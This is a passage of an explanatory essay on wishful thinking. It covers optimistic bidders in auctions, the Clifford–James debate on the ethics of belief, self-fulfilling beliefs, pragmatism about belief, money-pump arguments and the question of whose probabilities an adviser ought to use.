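In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder pays what she bid, a wishful bidder bids too little because she thinks a low bid will probably win. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, her best plan is to bid what the thing is worth to her, whatever she believes about the others, so her optimism doesn't affect her bid. A seller facing wishful bidders earns less from the first-price auction than from the second-price one, although in the standard theory the two bring in the same amount on average.

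In a sad-loser auction, the winner pays nothing and the losers pay. A bidder who is sure she will win hardly minds this rule. Chan and Kovach find that a version of this auction earns the seller the most, and that it earns more when bidders are more wishful.

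## Whether such beliefs can be rational

In 1877 the English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about the ship and considers overhauling it, but that would be expensive. Instead he talks himself out of his doubts, reasoning that the ship has come home from every earlier voyage and that Providence will surely protect so many families. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

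The shipowner may have little money to lose, because the insurance covers him if the ship sinks. But if the ship is unsound, he is about to drown people to save the cost of a refit, so he badly wants it to be sound.

### Clifford's argument

Clifford finds the shipowner guilty of the deaths, and thinks the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

1. A person's right to a belief depends on how she came by it, not on whether it turns out to be true.
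2. She earns that right only by patiently weighing the evidence. The shipowner stifled his doubts instead.
3. Every real belief influences what the believer does, either now or later.
4. Nobody's beliefs are a private matter, because other people depend on what she does and pick up her habits of thought.
5. Believing without enough evidence therefore wrongs other people, and it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone".

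One might object that the shipowner's fault was failing to inspect the ship, which he could have done while still believing in it. Clifford agrees that this was wrong, but replies that a man who already believes something, or wants to, can't investigate it fairly. Mayraz's farmers and bakers saw the same charts and made different forecasts, which gives this reply some support.

Clifford's argument is weaker when he extends it from these harmful beliefs to all beliefs. A woman who is hopeful about a bet she can't get out of doesn't seem to wrong anyone. Clifford answers that she makes herself credulous, much as a thief makes himself dishonest even if nobody misses the money. This psychological claim may be wrong. The experiments with shocks and losses found that some people are consistently more prone to wishful thinking than others, but they did not find that giving in to it once makes it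 easier to give in again.

Clifford's argument is a moral one, and someone alone on an island would escape most of it. Decision theory needs a narrower argument that leaves other people out. A probability is rational only so far as the person has reason to think it accurate. The fact that she would gain from a state gives her no reason to think the state is true. So the gain can't make a higher probability rational. (If her act is evidence about the state, as it was with the inherited trait, then that evidence justifies the change and her wishes don't.)

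### James's reply

About twenty years later, the American philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* that people want both to know the truth and to avoid error, and that someone who believed nothing would achieve only the second. Evidence can't settle how much risk of error is worth taking for a chance at the truth. James thought Clifford's answer came from a horror of being fooled, which is as much a passion as hope is. He compared that answer to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

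James allowed people to believe something out of hope only where evidence can't settle the question and the choice between two beliefs is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both beliefs seem possible to the person, and forced if she can't avoid choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and without one is not forced, because she can stay at home. A choice is momentous if it matters and won't come again, like an invitation to join a polar expedition. James wrote that we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth" about nature, and that we can usually wait for the evidence there.

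The shipowner's case fails this test because a shipwright could have settled the question. The standard bet also fails, because it forces a choice between acts but not between beliefs. A woman who has to take or refuse the bet can give the good state a probability of 0.4 and decide on that basis, without settling whether the state is true. Clifford would have no objection, since he thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities.

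### Beliefs that make themselves true

James's most persuasive cases are beliefs that help to make themselves true. A man who assumes a new acquaintance likes him is more trusting with her, and so she comes to like him. A few robbers can loot a train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists. If each passenger believed the others would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

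In *When wishful thinking works*, AlexMennen (2018) presents an idea from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that makes such cases precise. Suppose that when a person gives something a probability of q, its actual probability becomes f(q). Her belief is accurate if f(q) = q, and such a q is called a fixed point. If small changes in her belief make only small changes in the actual probability, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, though there may be several.

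In the post's example, a placebo can cure a patient's illness as long as she believes it will work, even if she knows it is a placebo. Suppose her chance of recovery is 20 per cent if she gives recovery a probability of 0.3 or less, 80 per cent if she gives it 0.7 or more, and rises steadily in between. The accurate beliefs are then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The evidence doesn't favour any one of them, because whichever she adopts will be right. She may as well adopt 0.8 and improve her chances.

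*Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality*, another forum post, describes a simpler case, in which a box will contain a diamond if you believe it does. Waiting for evidence before believing would be pointless, since none will appear until you believe.

Sometimes an inaccurate belief would do even more good. Suppose a runner's chance of finishing a race is 0.3 plus half the probability she gives to finishing. Her only accurate belief is 0.6, but if she were certain of finishing, her chance would be 0.8. AlexMennen argues that she can't choose to be certain for this reason. If she chooses certainty because it would give her a chance of 0.8, then she really believes 0.8. But believing 0.8 gives her a chance of only 0.7, believing 0.7 gives her 0.65, and so on down to 0.6. This argument applies to a runner who knowingly picks her own belief. A coach could still raise her chance to 0.8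 by convincing her that she can't fail.

### States that belief cannot change

In the standard bet, the good state has a probability of 0.4 whatever anyone believes, so f(q) is always 0.4 and 0.4 is the only accurate belief. An optimist who takes the bet and comes to believe the good state's probability is 0.83 hasn't made it any more likely, so she can't use the placebo patient's defence.

This is easy to miss because the bettor's belief and her choice to take the bet can support each other, even though nothing else supports either. The placebo patient's belief changes how often she recovers, while the bettor's belief changes only how often she expects to win.

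The shipowner and the worker with the solvent are in a worse position, because holding their beliefs makes those beliefs less likely to be true. If the shipowner had doubted his ship, he would have refitted it and made it safer. If the worker thinks she won't fall ill, she doesn't wear her mask, which makes her more likely to fall ill.

James's defence of religious belief goes further than his cases of self-fulfilling belief, since believing in God presumably doesn't make God exist. He argued that the evidence can't decide the question, that belief does people good even now if religion is true, and that proof may never come to those unwilling to believe without it. *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* reports that some philosophers therefore read his essay as an early defence of believing things for their benefits.

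### Believing for the benefits

In many of the economic models, the main benefit of a hopeful belief is anticipatory utility. For example, a woman who has inherited the standard bet and can't get rid of it has no decision to make, and her beliefs can't affect the result. While she waits, she expects to lose 0.2 if she is realistic, but to gain 1 if she is certain of the good state. It is hard to see how the pleasure she gets from that certainty harms anyone, though Clifford would call it "a stolen one".

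A more common objection is that people can't believe things for such reasons. James himself pointed out that nobody can decide to believe that the two one-dollar bills in his pocket are worth a hundred dollars. If someone offered the woman £1,000 to be certain of winning, she would want to be certain, but the offer wouldn't convince her. Leary (2021) explains in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* that, according to opponents of practical reasons for belief, the benefits of a belief are reasons to want it and to cause oneself to have it, but not reasons to hold it. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to bring about the belief by taking holy water and having masses said.

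Most of the economists avoid the objection by assuming that the person is unaware of the bias. But then the pleasure explains her belief that she will win, though it isn't her reason for holding it. The process that makes her hopeful may be good for her even if the belief is unreasonable.

*An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024) sorts current views into evidentialism, where only evidence can be a reason for belief; moderate pragmatism, where benefits can also be reasons; and radical pragmatism, where practical reasons ultimately determine what one should believe. An evidentialist would tell the woman to believe 0.4. A radical pragmatist would tell her to be certain if that is best for her overall. A moderate pragmatist has to weigh the evidence against the pleasure, and it isn't obvious how to do that. Radical pragmatists can fairly say that people usually do best by following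 the evidence because they have to act on what they believe, but this doesn't apply to the woman if she can no longer sell her bet.

Practical matters may also affect belief without being reasons for it. *Reasons and belief* (Fogal 2024) contrasts pragmatism with pragmatic encroachment, which is usually the view that a person needs more evidence to be justified in believing something when a mistake would be worse. This makes the shipowner's position harder to defend, because with so many lives at risk he needs unusually strong evidence. In wishful thinking, people tend to settle for less evidence when more is at stake.

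Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, suggest that practical matters can shift a threshold for belief without changing what the evidence justifies. They discuss someone whose friend sets out to get a PhD. Suppose the evidence gives the student a 70 per cent chance of finishing. Loyalty might be a good reason for her friend to treat that as enough to believe she will finish, while a bank considering a loan might want more. Her friend and the bank can still agree on the 70 per cent. This view doesn't defend the optimist, because her probability itself moves from 0.4 to 0.83.

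Even if pleasure could justify certainty while the woman waits, it wouldn't justify buying a second copy of the bet. Augias and Barreto describe such mistakes as "motivated errors", in which someone who has chosen a pleasant belief acts as if she reasoned badly. To avoid them, she would have to use a different probability for decisions than the one she hopes with. Clifford thought that nobody could separate belief from action like this, and Brunnermeier and Parker assume the same in their model.

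### Whether other people can exploit her

Philosophers often test whether preferences are rational by asking whether someone could use them to take a person's money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean who has three job contracts to offer. A professor prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the professor is back with the original contract and has lost $60.

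A pessimist whose beliefs follow what she holds is open to a similar trick. Suppose her coefficient is −1 and all payments are in units of utility. While she holds nothing, the standard bet is worth −0.2 to her, so she will take it if a dealer pays her just over 0.2. Once she holds it, her probability for the good state is

0.4 × e^(−1) ÷ (0.4 × e^(−1) + 0.6 × e) = 0.083.

The bet is now worth 0.083 − 0.917 = −0.83 to her, so she will pay up to 0.83 to get rid of it. If the dealer gives her 0.21 to take the bet and then charges her 0.83 to take it back, she loses 0.62 whichever state is true. She then holds nothing again, so her probability returns to 0.4, and the dealer can repeat the trades without having any opinion about the state.

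The same dealer would lose money to an optimist with a coefficient of 1, because he would have to pay her 0.2 to take the bet and then 0.66 to give it back. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) makes a similar observation about ordinary goods. A two-step cycle like the pessimist's is the opposite of the endowment effect, in which owners ask more than buyers offer.

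A longer series of trades can't trap the optimist either. To see why, take the quantity that measured what an act was worth to Caplin and Leahy's optimist:

V(h) = (1 ÷ k) × ln Σ p(s) × e^(k × u(h(s))).

If the payoff of h in state s rises slightly, V rises by that amount times P_h(s), her probability for s when she holds h. When k is positive, V also curves upwards, so for any other act g

V(g) ≥ V(h) + Σ P_h(s) × [u(g(s)) − u(h(s))].

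She swaps h for g only if the sum on the right is positive, so every swap raises V. A series of trades that left her worse off in every state would lower V, so she can never make such a series. When k is negative, V curves downwards and the inequality reverses, so the pessimist has no such protection. Munro and Sugden use much the same method for one of their examples, where every willing exchange moves a person up a fixed long-run ranking.

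The optimist can still lose heavily, because each copy of the bet makes her willing to pay more for the next.

| Copies she holds | Her probability for the good state | The most she will pay for another copy | Unbiased value of another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 (the seller must pay her) | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.66 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.99 | −0.20 |

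If she buys four copies at these prices, she pays 2.40. She gains 1.60 if the state is good and loses 6.40 if it is bad, an average loss of 3.20 by the unbiased probabilities. The seller can't be sure of a profit, and he needs to know the odds to be confident that he is selling her a bad bet.

The optimist's and the pessimist's beliefs are equally biased, because the bet multiplies the optimist's odds by 7.4 and divides the pessimist's by 7.4. But only the pessimist can be money-pumped into a sure loss, so avoiding the money pump is no evidence that a person's beliefs are accurate.

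### What foresight would change

According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, a money pump shows that someone is irrational only if she knows in advance what offers she will face. Losing money to someone who simply knows more isn't a sign of irrationality. But a pessimist who knows the offers can work backwards and see that she will pay 0.83 to get out of the bet. Accepting the bet with 0.21 would therefore lose her 0.62 overall, so she refuses. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) calls this the foresight response. An optimist who holds nothing would likewise refuse the first copy if she saw that it would lead her to pay 0.66 for a second.

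*Money-Pump Arguments* also describes a pump that works on people with foresight, but it assumes stable preferences, which the pessimist doesn't have. She can still lose money needlessly. Suppose she has inherited the bet. She can pay one dealer 0.5 to take it, but she knows that a second dealer will then offer her 0.21 to take it back, and that by then she will want to accept. That would leave her with the bet and 0.29 poorer. She therefore prefers to pay 0.7 to a third dealer, whose contract forbids her to take it back. In every state, this leaves her 0.2 worse off than if she had paid the first dealer and refused the second dealer's offer.

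She would save the 0.2 if she could make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) argues that rationality doesn't require this, because rationality applies to each action and not to the whole series. The paper also questions whether exploitability always proves irrationality, by comparing cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle that, roughly, forbids a person to expect her probability to rise, or to fall, when she will get no new evidence.

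The pessimist violates Reflection, since she can predict that taking the bet will lower her probability from 0.4 to 0.083 even though she will learn nothing about the state. This seems a more basic fault than losing money. It also makes foresight an awkward remedy, because if she fully understood why her probability had fallen, she would have a good reason to return to 0.4.

Many people may lack this foresight. Munro and Sugden cite some evidence that people fail to predict how owning a thing will change their preferences. People who do expect such a change can bind themselves in advance. Mayraz suggests that investors might do this by committing to a portfolio.

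### Whose probabilities an adviser should use

Suppose an optimist with a coefficient of 1 has taken the standard bet. An adviser who wants what is best for her could judge her position in three ways. The bet is worth 0.66 by her own probability of 0.83 and −0.2 by the unbiased probability. Her wellbeing is 0.46 by Brunnermeier and Parker's measure, which adds the pleasure of expecting 0.66 to the average payoff of −0.2.

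She has more than one probability, so an adviser who uses her own out of respect must still choose which. She thought the bet was a bad one before she took it and a good one afterwards. An adviser who always agreed with her current belief would advise her to refuse the bet and, if she took it anyway, tell her she had chosen well. The unbiased probability is arguably hers too, since it is what she would believe if she had nothing at stake. But it is hard to find out, especially if the adviser has a stake of his own.

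A regulator who uses accurate probabilities may still need to consider people's mistaken beliefs. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, imagine a town whose citizens wrongly think their water is contaminated. A populist official, who judges their welfare by their own beliefs, may pay to clean it. A paternalist official uses his own beliefs and knows the water is safe, but he may clean it too, because he has to take the citizens' behaviour into account. If they are spending heavily on bottled water, for example, an unnecessary treatment plant could leave them better off.

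A policymaker may not know whose beliefs are right. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, give the example of two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow's filling is natural or artificial. Joe is 90 per cent sure that it is natural, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is artificial. To settle the bet, they have to cut the pillow open and share the $50 cost of a new one. Each expects to gain $55, but together they are certain to lose $50. Their 2014 paper of the same title defines an allocation as "belief-neutral" inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the people's beliefs. A policymaker can therefore object to the bet without knowing what is in the pillow. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers the harder case of a planner who suspects that people's beliefs are distorted but has to choose one belief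 to use.

One could apply the belief-neutral test to a single person whose beliefs change with what she holds. The pessimist loses 0.62 in her dealings with the dealer whatever probability is used, so an adviser can object to them without knowing the odds. The optimist's bet is bad if the probability is 0.4 and good if it is 0.83, so the test is inconclusive.

An adviser who uses the unbiased probability still has to decide how much the optimist's hope is worth. Suppose someone offers to take the bet off the optimist's hands for 0.1. If only results matter, she should accept, because keeping the bet loses her 0.2 on average. If a unit of hope counts as much as a unit of gain, she should keep it, because she would otherwise lose the pleasure of expecting 0.66.
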